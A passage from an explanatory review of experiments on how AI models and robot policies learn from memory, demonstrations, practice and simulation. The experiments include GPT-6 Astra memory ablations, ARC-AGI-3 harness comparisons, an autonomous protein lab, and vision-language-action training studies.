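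Isola's main prediction is that robots will quickly become more capable. A model that runs in a data centre could control any robot with an internet connection, without new hardware, so a factory arm might become intelligent through a software update. In the charger experiment, however, the model took between 2.6 and 3.7 hours to develop a program that worked at least 87% of the time, even with demonstrations on request, and people had to be there to reset the scene. That is a short time for a robot that will repeat one job thousands of times, but a long time for one that has to handle a different plug and socket every day. The owner of a hundred identical robots could copy the finished program to all of them, provided that their cameras and surroundings are also alike.

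## The same AI model with and without its own experience

A finished program can preserve what a robot has learned. A model can also keep a record of its actions and their results, and read it before choosing its next move. This is *in-context learning*, in which a model uses information in its current input without changing its weights. Experiments that supply or withhold this record come closest to the two-way test of experience and reasoning proposed at the start.

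### Twelve tasks on a real robot

*Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 tasks with a real two-armed robot, including picking up a key, moving bread with tongs and folding a towel. Astra had three trials at each task under each condition, with at most 100 decisions per trial, and people judged whether it succeeded.

Without memory, Astra saw the instruction, the current camera images and the arms' positions, but nothing from earlier in the trial. It succeeded in 2 of 36 trials. With memory, it could also read what it had recently seen and done, what it had intended, and what had happened, and it succeeded in 19 trials. The third condition added a harness called LEXP. One part divides the task into steps and tracks progress. Another writes down lessons, each with a note of when it applies, and gives Astra a line of advice before its next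 move. With LEXP, Astra succeeded in 23 trials.

The jump from 2 to 19 successes is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 19 and 23 could easily be chance. LEXP's entire lead comes from three tasks: moving the bread, sorting rubbish from toiletries, and finding the drawer that held a sheet of stickers. On these, Astra succeeded in 7 of 9 trials with LEXP and in 3 of 9 with memory alone. On the other nine tasks, it succeeded in 16 of 27 trials either way.

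Zeng and colleagues used the same three tasks to test which parts of LEXP mattered. Without the planner, successes fell from 7 to 4, and without the retained lessons they fell to 3. Planning and lessons therefore seem to contribute about equally, and neither helped much without the other. But even if the lessons made no difference, a gap as large as 7 against 3 would appear by chance about 15% of the time. If the researchers picked these tasks because LEXP had done well on them, the 7 is probably also a slight overestimate.

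On its first attempt at the bread task, Astra took 333 seconds to start turning the tongs so that a camera could see their tips. It recorded a lesson about when this was worth doing. On the next two attempts, it began a similar check in under 90 seconds, this time by moving the camera on its free arm. The lesson is local because the parts of the tongs that are hidden depend on where this robot's cameras are.

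### Which models benefit

Zeng and colleagues also tested two other models on three tasks that involved picking up a small object (a cable tie, a key and a hex key):

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 9 | 8 of 9 | +89 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | +44 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 | −11 points |

Testing the models only without memory would have shown almost no difference between them, and testing only Sol would have suggested that memory is useless. In the earlier notation, r is Sol, r′ is Astra, e is no memory and e′ is memory. Switching to Astra, the better model, without adding memory changes success by P(r′, e) − P(r, e) = −11 points. Adding memory to Sol changes it by P(r, e′) − P(r, e), which is also −11 points. Making both changes raises success by 78 points.

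Neither reasoning nor experience seems to help much here when the other is close to zero, which makes it harder to label a task as interaction-limited. For Opus 5.5, picking up small objects is interaction-limited, because memory adds 44 points and switching to Astra without memory adds nothing. For Sol, neither adding memory nor switching to Astra helps on its own, so asking which matters more makes little sense. Berman and colleagues saw a similar pattern in balancing a pendulum, where newer models gained more than older ones from repeated attempts.

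With nine trials in each cell, only the largest differences are reliable. These include Astra's gain from memory and its lead over Sol with memory, but its lead over Opus 5.5 could be chance. The ranking was the same over all 12 tasks with memory, where Astra succeeded in 19 of 36 trials, Opus 5.5 in 11 and Sol in none. However, Zeng and colleagues report results without memory on the other nine tasks only for Astra.

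The models also differ in ways other than reasoning ability. A model that fails 36 times out of 36 may be misreading the images or formatting its commands incorrectly, in which case a record of its failures would not help much. So the table shows that some models can use experience much better than others, but not that reasoning ability is the reason.

Astra never swept up the debris or folded the towel under any condition, with or without memory. Both tasks need two arms working together. Videos of people folding towels did change what it tried. After a flawless demonstration, it grasped the near corners, retried the fold and gave up. When the demonstration included recovering from mistakes, it checked that it was holding the edge and pulled the towel closer. This agrees with the advice from imitation learning that demonstrations should include recoveries.

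### Remembering the last few seconds

Removing a model's memory also removes its record of what the robot just did, so much of the rise from 2 successes to 19 may come from remembering recent actions rather than from experience. LEXP's lessons don't resolve this, because they can come from the current trial as well as from earlier ones.

The simulated tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that forgetfulness explains a good deal. Their starting software set-up already let Astra see its earlier notes, commands and results, along with the latest two sets of images. A new set-up that kept all the images added only 5 points out of 100. Experience from other attempts made little difference in any form. Astra scored 38.0 without it, 39.9 with a visual demonstration, 37.0 with a library of operations it had built itself, and 35.2 with a written record of movements.

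Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Zeva*, come closer to separating the two kinds of memory. Their robot works at a chemistry bench and uses a trained policy whose weights stay fixed. One memory holds the latest movements and their effects, and the system clears it before each new attempt. The other lasts from one attempt to the next at the same arrangement of objects. The researchers switched off each memory, and then both, on five tasks such as pouring water and titration, with 20 trials per task. Averaging their success rates over the five tasks gives:

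| | No memory between attempts | Memory between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No memory within an attempt | 42% | 55% |
| Memory within an attempt | 65% | 78% |

Remembering the current attempt adds 23 points and remembering earlier attempts adds 13, so nearly two thirds of the total gain comes from short-term memory. Each kind of memory adds the same amount here whether or not the model has the other.

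The 13 points may overstate the value of earlier attempts, because the longer memory also stores the current attempt. The policy had also learned to act with both memories, so removing one may have confused it. Changing the memory can confuse the policy. When Chen and colleagues replaced the stored records with random ones from other tasks, success at picking up a test tube fell from 100% to 55%, below the 65% it achieved with no memory. With records from other tasks in which a movement had a similar physical effect, success was 95%. Experience can therefore transfer between tasks if the robot can tell which parts of it apply.

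Chen and colleagues also report that success in simulated kitchen tasks rose from 26% to 73% over repeated attempts. This is much weaker evidence of learning, because they count an arrangement as solved once any attempt succeeds. A robot that learned nothing and had a 26% chance of success on each attempt would solve about 70% of the arrangements within four attempts, or somewhat fewer if some arrangements were harder than others.

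### When a longer record does harm

If experience helps, a longer record of it should help more, but sometimes it doesn't. In *HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model steers a simulated human body through a house to find an object and, if it is a seat, to sit on it. The model chooses a movement every half second, and separate software carries it out and keeps the body upright. The researchers varied how much of the past one model, Gemma-4-31B, could see:

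| Record available to the model | Reached the object | Sat on it |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier steps | 11% | 0% |
| Text of the last 10 steps | 27% | 18.9% |
| Text of the last 20 steps | 27% | 7.5% |
| Text of the last 100 steps | 26% | 11.3% |
| Text of the last 10 steps, with 10 images instead of one | 13% | 3.8% |

Nearly all the benefit came from remembering the last ten steps, which last five seconds. The apparent harm from a longer text record may be chance, since the percentages for sitting imply only about 10 successes against 4. The harm from extra images is less likely to be chance, because the model reached the object half as often across 100 episodes. The researchers think old images distracted the model from the current view.

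A model also can't learn from what its record leaves out. Across nine models, the most common reason for failing to sit after reaching the seat was lowering the body with nothing beneath it. The models had no sense of touch and no reading of the body's position. When an arm knocked over a chair, the history included this only if the model had noticed it in the picture. In terms of the H/C floor, each such event supplied almost no information, and a longer list of them would have added little.

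How the software organises the record matters too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboHarness-RL*, a different group, had a small model called Qwen3.5-9B command simulated robot arms. They compared a complete raw history with an organised one, which kept recent steps in detail, summarised older ones and listed failures separately. They tested the model before training, and again after it had copied successful demonstrations by GPT-6 Astra and then practised with reinforcement learning. These are its success rates on a collection of two-armed tasks:

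| Record available to the model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 20.4% |
| Complete raw history | 8.4% | 28.0% |
| Organised history | 20.0% | 44.0% |

The raw history may have hurt the untrained model, though the difference is only about 11 successes in 250. After training, raw history helped. The organised history added 7 points before training and 24 afterwards, so the more capable version again gained more from a record of its own actions. Part of the larger gain may come from familiarity, because the model had trained with the organised history.

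Organising a record can also discard useful information. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested models on text adventure games and found that they often did worse with special memory systems than with the full history. One model, GLM-4.6, completed 61% of its tasks with the full history and between 39% and 51% with three memory systems. The researchers suspect that the memory systems' summaries dropped details the model later needed.

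Stronger models may need less help with a long record. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, every task depends on remembering something from earlier in the episode, such as how many times an event has happened. Astra succeeded 92% of the time, about the same as the 90.5% people had achieved using a different interface.

### Practice that reasoning did not replace

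The small model in *RoboHarness-RL* also learned through practice to do a task that Astra, a stronger reasoner, had failed at without practice. Astra tried 21 times to put a particular moka pot on a stove in simulation and failed every time, so the small model had no demonstration of this task to copy. After copying Astra's other demonstrations, the small model failed in all ten tests. After reinforcement learning, with roughly 2,400 attempts across all the tasks, it succeeded in seven of ten. This is one striking case among many tasks, and the small model was still poor at long jobs.

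Practice through reinforcement learning also changed how the model responded to failure. Before practice, it would sometimes send the same rejected command until it ran out of turns. Pointless repeats made up 10.4% of its calls before practice and 2.8% afterwards. So part of what it learned was how to use feedback better, which should make later experience more valuable.

A few failures may give even a strong model too little information to learn from. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra wrote code for a robot hand with several fingers, but the code failed even after Astra had summarised its mistakes and a person had given it a hint. When Astra followed grasping scripts written by people, the hand picked up a toy in every trial. This supports version (b) of the claim, since Astra could use what others knew about grasping but could not work it out from its own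 few failures.

### Games with unknown rules

Astra learned much more quickly in ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests for AI. The games come without instructions, so a player has to try the controls to see what they do, work out the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The games require very little prior knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

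ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table shows Astra's scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
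|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped Astra a good deal when it had only its notes, and hardly at all when it kept its earlier thinking. This seems to contradict the robot results, but Astra could explore the games in both cases, so neither column shows it without experience. The harnesses differ in how much of its understanding Astra keeps from one move to the next. With more reasoning, it can probably write better notes and work out again some of what it has lost, so reasoning partly substitutes for memory. Scores near 100% also leave little room for more reasoning to help.

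Astra also needed little experience. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after AI systems learned to finish the games. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median for each level among those who completed it. Participants received a bonus for each game they completed, so they had no financial reason to save actions and might have been able to use fewer. Even so, the result is strong evidence that Astra can learn a new game of this kind from no more interaction than an ordinary person needs.

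Astra did this by turning its observations into compact rules. In a version of the test where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards by writing a program to find routes, adding the combat rules, modelling the guards' movements, and checking its predictions against what happened.

This method works well when rules, once found, stay true. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one trial can be enough to answer a question. Their designers also chose rules that an ordinary person could discover in a short session, so H, the uncertainty the player has to remove, can't be very large. In a workshop, a screw may go straight into one board and crooked into the next. A joint may fail because of the glue, the wood or the weather, and a carpenter may need many trials to separate these causes. ARC Prize warns that its games do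 not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Astra failed to fold a towel despite its near-perfect scores in the games, which suggests that the warning is justified.

### Failing to look

A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to explore, since nothing else reveals the goal. Most work comes with a goal already attached, and an agent can reach it without learning much about the place. Liu and colleagues measured this in their text games. The agents first carried out tasks, such as fetching an object from a locked container, and then took a quiz about the rooms and their contents. GPT-5.1 got these shares of the questions right:

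| Question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Where is this object? | 63% |
| Are these two places connected? | 52% |
| In which direction does this room lie? | 46% |
| Which key fits this lock? | 44% |
| Is this container locked, or open? | 36% |

An agent can often answer the question about location after a single look, but it learns that a box is locked only by trying to open it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that agents explore too little, rather than that they recall poorly. Developers train agents to finish tasks in few steps, so an agent has no reason to try opening a box that its task doesn't involve.

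The scoring weakens that explanation, though it remains plausible. If an agent never had a chance to observe the answer, the quiz treats the question as unanswerable, and the agent apparently earns the mark by recognising this. An agent that ignored the box could therefore still do well by admitting that it didn't know, so the low scores may reflect overconfidence as much as a lack of exploration. The scoring could also explain why Qwen3-32B did better on the quiz than GPT-5.1 (59% against 50%) despite completing fewer of the tasks (34% against 69%), since an agent that gets less far has more questions to which "I can't know" is the right answer.

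Either fault would limit what an agent learns from experience, because it won't go back to check something it doesn't realise it missed. Chen and colleagues mention a related limitation of their chemistry robot, which learns only from attempts at the task and never makes a movement just to find something out. A good apprentice might tap the glassware or try an empty pour first. So a hundred attempts may teach a robot less than they would teach a person who used a few of them as experiments.

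### Six rounds in an automated laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave a model feedback from real experiments on a much larger scale. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting GPT-5 to a laboratory where machines do most of the work. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of DNA, the contents of broken-open cells, and many other ingredients. GPT-5 chose the recipes, the laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The laboratory tested 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months. The lowest cost fell in every round, and the best recipe produced protein at $422 a gram, down from the previous record of $698.

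Smith and colleagues compare successive rounds, with no parallel version of GPT-5 working without the results, so what looks like steady learning from experience may partly have other causes. GPT-5 did design the first round from prior knowledge alone, but by the later rounds much more than its experience had changed. Staff bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract. Before the fourth round they also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software, more detailed measurements and a paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped in that round, and there is no way to tell how much of the jump came from the earlier results.

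The second round provides the clearest evidence of learning. The extra ingredients had not yet arrived, and the laboratory tested only 1,656 recipes, compared with 7,502 in the first round, so GPT-5 had fewer chances to find a good one by luck. It still found cheaper recipes with similar yields. Better handling of the liquids could explain part of this improvement. In early notebook entries, GPT-5 had criticised the large differences between identical samples, and staff had then changed some of the stock solutions.

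Reasoning from prior knowledge also contributed. Before GPT-5 had the paper on the previous record, it had proposed several of the ingredients critical to that record's low costs. It left another ingredient, nicotinamide, off its list of priorities but later tried it, and all the best recipes contained it. GPT-5 could have learned nicotinamide's value from the trials or from the paper.

OpenAI describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. To test this, the laboratory could run the last round twice, with the same ingredients, papers and number of recipes, but show GPT-5 the earlier results in only one run. It could also give those results to an ordinary statistical program to see how much GPT-5's reasoning adds to the experience. Repeating both runs with a stronger model would show whether better reasoning makes the earlier results more useful, as it may have done for the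 robots, or makes some of the experiments unnecessary.

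## Robots trained on physical data

A general model that reads notes on its earlier attempts learns without changing its weights. Most robot developers instead change the weights, by training a network on recordings of physical work. Their experiments show how much of a robot's experience has to come from the place where it will work, and how much from its own practice.

### From demonstrations to practice

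Developers of a vision-language-action model usually start with a network already trained on pictures and text from the web. They then train it on demonstrations, in which a person steers a robot while a computer records the camera images and the movements. *π0.5* (2025), by the company Physical Intelligence, describes a model trained on about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes. The company also used recordings of fixed arms in a wider range of homes and of many kinds of robot in laboratories, along with captioned pictures and questions from the web. People labelled the stages of longer jobs with short descriptions such as "pick up pillow".

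Often several movements would be correct. If half the demonstrators reach to the left of a cup and half to the right, the average of their movements knocks the cup over. Many developers avoid this with a method called flow matching. Let A be a recorded movement, ε random noise, and τ a number between 0 and 1. During training, the network receives the mixture (1 − τ)ε + τA and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot acts, the network starts from fresh noise and repeatedly adjusts it in the predicted direction, in a few small steps (ten for π0.5). Depending on the noise, the result is a reach to the left or to the right, and seldom something in between.

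All this is imitation learning, so small errors can still compound once the robot acts on its own. Some developers therefore add a practice stage, in which the robot attempts the task, people or software judge the results, and the developers train the network again on the attempts and judgments.

### Does variety replace local experience?

Physical Intelligence tested whether a robot needs experience of the home it will work in by training versions of π0.5 on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version was trained on the same number of different examples, so only the variety of locations changed. The researchers tested the versions in mock homes that weren't in those recordings, on putting dishes in a sink, packing a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well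 as one trained on recordings from the test homes themselves.

Variety in the training locations seems to have replaced local experience here, but only alongside the other data. Without the data from other robots and the web, the 104-location version did much worse, and so did the version trained in the test homes. Even a robot trained on recordings from the rooms it would work in needed to learn about handling things from other robots in other places.

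The tasks also required little local knowledge beyond what the cameras could supply. A robot can see where the sink is when it arrives, but not which drawer holds the sharp knives or that one cupboard door must be lifted to open. *π0.5* reports persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cupboards that were physically hard for the robot to open.

An earlier experiment separated the effect of variety from that of quantity. Lin and colleagues, in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They found that performance in new places, with new objects, followed roughly a power law in the number of training places and objects, so each doubling had about the same proportional effect. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping.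 *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which reviews this evidence, puts the limit at about 50 demonstrations for each place and object. It also reports that scores for pouring water rose from 0.14 out of 1 with one training place to 0.74 with sixteen. Using four objects in each of the sixteen places, instead of one, made no difference.

Lin and colleagues then applied this to two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected demonstrations for one afternoon, and the resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time in eight places that were not in the training data. Each policy could do only one task, so the result is weak evidence of how much data a general-purpose robot would need.

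Newer studies mostly agree that varied training data is valuable. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), training on 500 hours of varied recordings led to a score of 50% on new tests, compared with 33% for 500 hours of repetitive recordings. *EgoVerse* (2026), which used first-person video of people at work, reports that variety of scenes was the most reliable source of improvement. It measured how well a network predicted people's movements, which is only indirect evidence about robots.

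But the benefit depends on what varies during practice. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes policies that practised with one object in up to sixteen scenes. They improved by as much as 36.5 percentage points in unseen scenes. With unseen objects, one training method left them worse than before, while the other made them worse when there were few scenes but reversed that loss as the number of scenes grew. When the researchers compared practice in eight scenes with practice on eight objects, the varied scenes prepared the policies better for a new scene, and the varied objects better for a new object.

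More data of the same kind sometimes hardly helps. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tested whether robots could pick out a named object from several. When the objects were placed entirely at random, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not meaningfully improve a small model, SmolVLA, and improved π0.5 only a little. When the placement was less random, the models seem to have relied mainly on where an object usually lay rather than on its name. They had learned a local regularity that happened to work in training, which is a risk with any experience that doesn't vary enough.

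### What a larger model adds

Better prior knowledge can reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the vision-language model from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, but kept the part of the network that turns its output into movements the same. On one set of simulated tasks, the largest model succeeded 87.8% of the time with 10 demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter model succeeded 85.6% of the time with 50.

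Their results on simulated kitchen tasks, in unfamiliar kitchens, allow a rough comparison of the two gains:

| Vision-language model | 30 demonstrations per task | 100 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 32 billion parameters | 22–26% | 43–46% |
| 552 billion parameters | 30.7% | 54.9% |

Increasing the demonstrations from 30 to 100 adds about 20 points for the smaller models and 24 for the largest. Switching from the best smaller model to the largest adds about 5 points with 30 demonstrations and 9 with 100. Over these ranges, more experience helped more than a larger model did, and the largest model gained slightly more from the same experience. However, the demonstrations came from other kitchens, so they gave the models no experience of the test setting. A larger model differs from a smaller one in knowledge and perception as well as reasoning. ScaleVLA produces movements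 without writing out reasoning, so what it learned beforehand about images and instructions probably explains most of its lead.

On a real two-armed robot, the largest model plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 4 of 10 for a 2-billion-parameter model. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Most of the improvement came in aligning and inserting the plug, the kind of step on which general models controlling a robot directly had performed worst. The network still needed demonstrations to learn the movement, but it learned more from them.

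### What practice adds

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a robot's own practice teaches it something that demonstrations don't. Their system is called HIL-SERL. People first gave 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task and trained a program to recognise success from camera images. The robot then practised while a person watched and took over when it got stuck, less and less often as it improved. The researchers compared this with a policy that had the same number of attempts and about as much human help, but learned only by copying what people did. These are some of the results, from 100 trials per task:

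| Task | Copying people | Learning from results too | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 29% | 100% | 1.5 hours |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 26% | 100% | 2.5 hours |
| Clip a cable in place | 95% | 100% | 1.25 hours |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 2 hours |
| Fit a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 6 hours |

Across all the tasks, the average success rate was 49.7% for copying and 100% for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task instead of 9.6, because people demonstrated the tasks more slowly than necessary and copying reproduced their pace.

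Both policies in the table had practiced in the setting. The one that copied people used a version of DAgger, in which an expert corrects the learner's own attempts, while the other also learned from success and failure. For two tasks, Luo and colleagues also tried copying 200 demonstrations without any practice, which succeeded 12% of the time with the memory card and 35% with the dashboard. Practice with corrections raised these figures to 29% and 41%, and learning from results raised both to 100%. For flipping an object in a pan, using ten times as many demonstrations did not improve the success rate, which was 47% with 20 and 46% with 200.

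Practice alone didn't work either. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks the researchers tested this way. With demonstrations but no corrections, it always flipped the object, inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled the dashboard. Like the operator of the machine that simply works or doesn't, the robot learns very little from each failure, because its only feedback is whether the whole task succeeded. A demonstration brings it close enough to success to learn from the results.

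Training a robot for longer jobs requires a way to tell which movements helped. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a second network to predict how many steps remained until success. Suppose it predicts 40 steps, and after the robot has taken 10 it predicts 25. The prediction has fallen by 15 in 10 steps, so the robot is 5 steps ahead. If a sleeve slips and the prediction instead rises to 55 over those 10 steps, the robot is 25 behind. The software labels each movement positive if the number of steps gained exceeds a threshold, and negative otherwise. The main network then learns from all the movements and their labels. When the robot works, its instructions specify positive movements.

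Adding practice more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour for varied laundry and for espresso, and roughly halved the failures. The success rate reached about 90% or higher on every task except varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised the number of successful jobs per hour by half. Assembling cardboard boxes took two rounds of 960 attempts, of which 360 included corrections. The number of successful jobs per hour fell after the first round but ended at twice its starting level. If each attempt took the ten minutes allowed for a box in the tests, 1,920 attempts would take 320 hours of robot time.

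People still had to reset the scene, judge each attempt and sometimes step in during training, but the finished policy made espresso for 13 hours without a break. In a separate test with one orange T-shirt, the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, raised its success rate to 97%. The robot could learn to avoid this mistake from its own results because the mistake was frequent and easy to recognise.

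### Coding agents that run the practice

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents, AI models that write and run software, organise most of a robot's practice. People gave the agents a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and commented on their work. The agents wrote programs that reset the scene, recognised success and kept the robot within safe limits. After this one-time preparation, and without human help, the agents read research papers, changed the training software, ran the robot, studied the recordings and decided what to try next.

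The agents eventually produced policies that succeeded within eight attempts 99% of the time at tasks such as sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. If the attempts were independent, a policy that worked only 44% of the time on each attempt would reach the same figure. They were not independent, because the robot could respond to its previous failure. Xiao and colleagues reasonably point out that recovering from mistakes is part of skill, but a robot that needs several tries is unsuitable for jobs that a failed first attempt can ruin.

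One task was to push a T-shaped block onto a target. Three agents, based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, all wrote programs that solved it in simulation, two of them within about two hours. With a real block and a real robot, two of the three failed. The agents were just as good at reasoning in both cases, but real friction and the real robot's movements were less predictable and varied between trials.

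Reasoning was still very useful because it helped the agents choose better experiments. In one run on the pin task, they tried dozens of ideas, and a few accounted for most of the progress. The best was to keep the practising policy close to the demonstrations, which added 10.8 points. An agent that knows the research literature can think of this sooner than one that makes random changes. But the agents couldn't learn from the literature which idea would work on this robot, and many of the ideas they tested brought no improvement.

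### Does it help a robot to think in words?

A policy can also reason while it acts. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking VLA*, trained a model that writes what should happen next, generates a picture of the expected result, writes how to get there, and only then moves. They removed parts of this sequence and tested each version on a real two-armed robot, with 20 trials per task:

| Version | Hang a cup | Make breakfast | Assemble an equation |
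|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Without the first text | 90% | 55% | 80% |
| Without the second text | 90% | 45% | 60% |
| Picture only | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Short description of the next step only | 90% | 45% | 50% |

The reasoning made no difference to hanging a cup, which takes one step. On the two long tasks, the full sequence did 25 to 40 points better than a picture or a short description alone. The 40-point gap on the equation task is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of at least 25 points, as on the breakfast task, would arise by chance about one time in five.

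The version with only a short description did no better on the equation than the version with only a picture, so words alone don't explain the gain. The table also has no version with neither a description nor a picture. The comparison with π0.5, which writes down the next step but generates no picture, may be a fairer measure of what the whole sequence adds. The full model beat it by 10 points on each long task, or two trials in 20. In simulation, the full model had the best average on the easier version of 20 tasks, but a model called XVLA did better on the harder version, with 35.4% against 29.3%.

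Lu and colleagues also left out the training stage in which the model learns movements from a large collection of robot recordings. Performance fell by 5 points on the cup task and 50 on the equation task. Experience of movement therefore mattered at least as much as reasoning, even on the task where reasoning helped most.

Much of the benefit of writing may also come during training. In the tests of π0.5, the best version wrote down each step before acting. The second best had learned to predict such descriptions in training but wrote none when acting. A version that had never learned from them did significantly worse. The results were worst when the researchers had GPT-4, by now an old model, choose the steps. GPT-4 had plenty of general knowledge about kitchens and bedrooms but had not learned which instructions this robot could carry out.

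### What is scarce

Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-wrote ENPIRE, argued in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap", roughly the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Reading 240 words a minute, day and night, a person would get through about 12.6 trillion words in that time. Amin and colleagues trained their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For scale, 30,000 hours would be less than three and a half years. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data from them as they work.

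The comparison probably overstates the shortage. An hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of folding laundry, and the results of Yu and colleagues suggest that robots can use much of what a model has learned from the web. For one narrow task, an afternoon of varied demonstrations was enough. The shortage matters more for a robot that is supposed to do any job in any home, because nobody has recorded most of those jobs.

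Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, agrees that robotics is short of data but expects scale to solve the problem, as it did for language models. He wants developers to begin with imitation on a very large scale and then use reinforcement learning in simulation. He argues that imitation alone will not make a robot reliable, and that people can't stand beside it and correct it on every new task. He also attributes GPT-6 Astra's skill with unfamiliar robots to its training on first-person video of people and recordings of remotely operated robots. If he is right, Astra was using people's physical experience as well as reasoning and written knowledge in the tests where it had no practice, as version (b) of the claim would predict.

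Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that more video will be enough. He argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record. Xiao and colleagues found that measuring the gripper's force was crucial for noticing when an object slipped, but the robots that folded laundry and made espresso used only cameras and the positions of their joints and grippers. Touch may matter most when the hand hides the object or when the object breaks before it visibly moves.

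If people have demonstrated a task by controlling the robot's own arms, hardware is a weaker explanation for the robot's failures at that task, though the hardware may still be too slow, or wear out too soon, to be worth buying. A perfect test score can also overstate a robot's reliability. A robot that succeeds in all of 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of nearly 3%, which would mean almost one failure a day if it did 30 jobs a day in somebody's home.

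### What simulation can and cannot supply

Practice in simulation is cheap and safe. Software can reset a scene instantly, track the exact position of every object, and run many copies at once. But a simulator only works out the consequences of what its builders put into it. For learning facts about the real setting, practising in a simulator is therefore closer to abstract reasoning than to interaction. Simulated attempts can't reveal that a particular drawer sticks unless somebody has put a sticking drawer into the simulation.

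Developers can allow for some of what they don't know. If a table's friction could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, they can vary it between attempts so that the policy learns to handle the whole range, though it may then be more cautious than a policy trained for the actual table. This works only for details that someone has thought to vary. The real depth camera's blindness at close range, which probably caused the charger program to fail, was not one of them.

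Vedder proposes using measurements to reproduce a real scene in a simulator, letting the robot practise there repeatedly, and returning the trained policy to the real scene. This should work well for shapes and positions, which cameras can measure. It is harder for friction, flexibility and wear, which someone usually has to discover by pushing, bending or using the object. The people taking the measurements must also know which details matter. Early laser builders, for example, didn't know that the length of a lead mattered.

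General strategies can transfer from simulation to real robots better than exact movements do. In a simulated kitchen, ENPIRE's agents found that a robot grasped objects more reliably if it first hovered above them. The same strategy then worked on a real robot that had to pick up scissors and cut a zip tie. Hovering first helps with many objects and surfaces, so it doesn't depend on the simulation getting friction exactly right.

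### Copying experience between machines

Robots can share experience while they are still practising. Xiao and colleagues ran eight identical two-armed robots, each with its own coding agent. The agents shared programs and results through Git, a system that software developers use to exchange code, and adopted what had worked for the others. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time to master pushing the block from about five hours to two, but increased total robot time from about 5 hours to 16. The agents also spent more of their time reading each other's work and less operating the robots.

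The agents could also pass on experience in writing. After the pin task, they wrote a summary of what they had learned, drawing on a log of every attempt, including the failures. The researchers gave the summary, but not the recordings or trained networks from the pin task, to new agents that had to insert a graphics card into a computer. The new agents reached a high success rate. The visitors to the laser laboratories lacked this kind of written record.

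Experience can pass between different kinds of robot. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model folded a T-shirt with a robot that had never been trained on laundry. The model did as well as expert operators did when they first tried folding with that robot. It had learned from other robots' successful and failed attempts, which were labelled for speed, quality and mistakes so that it would not simply copy the bad ones. After training partly on data from models that had already improved through practice, it also made espresso about as well as specialised models that had practised the task themselves.

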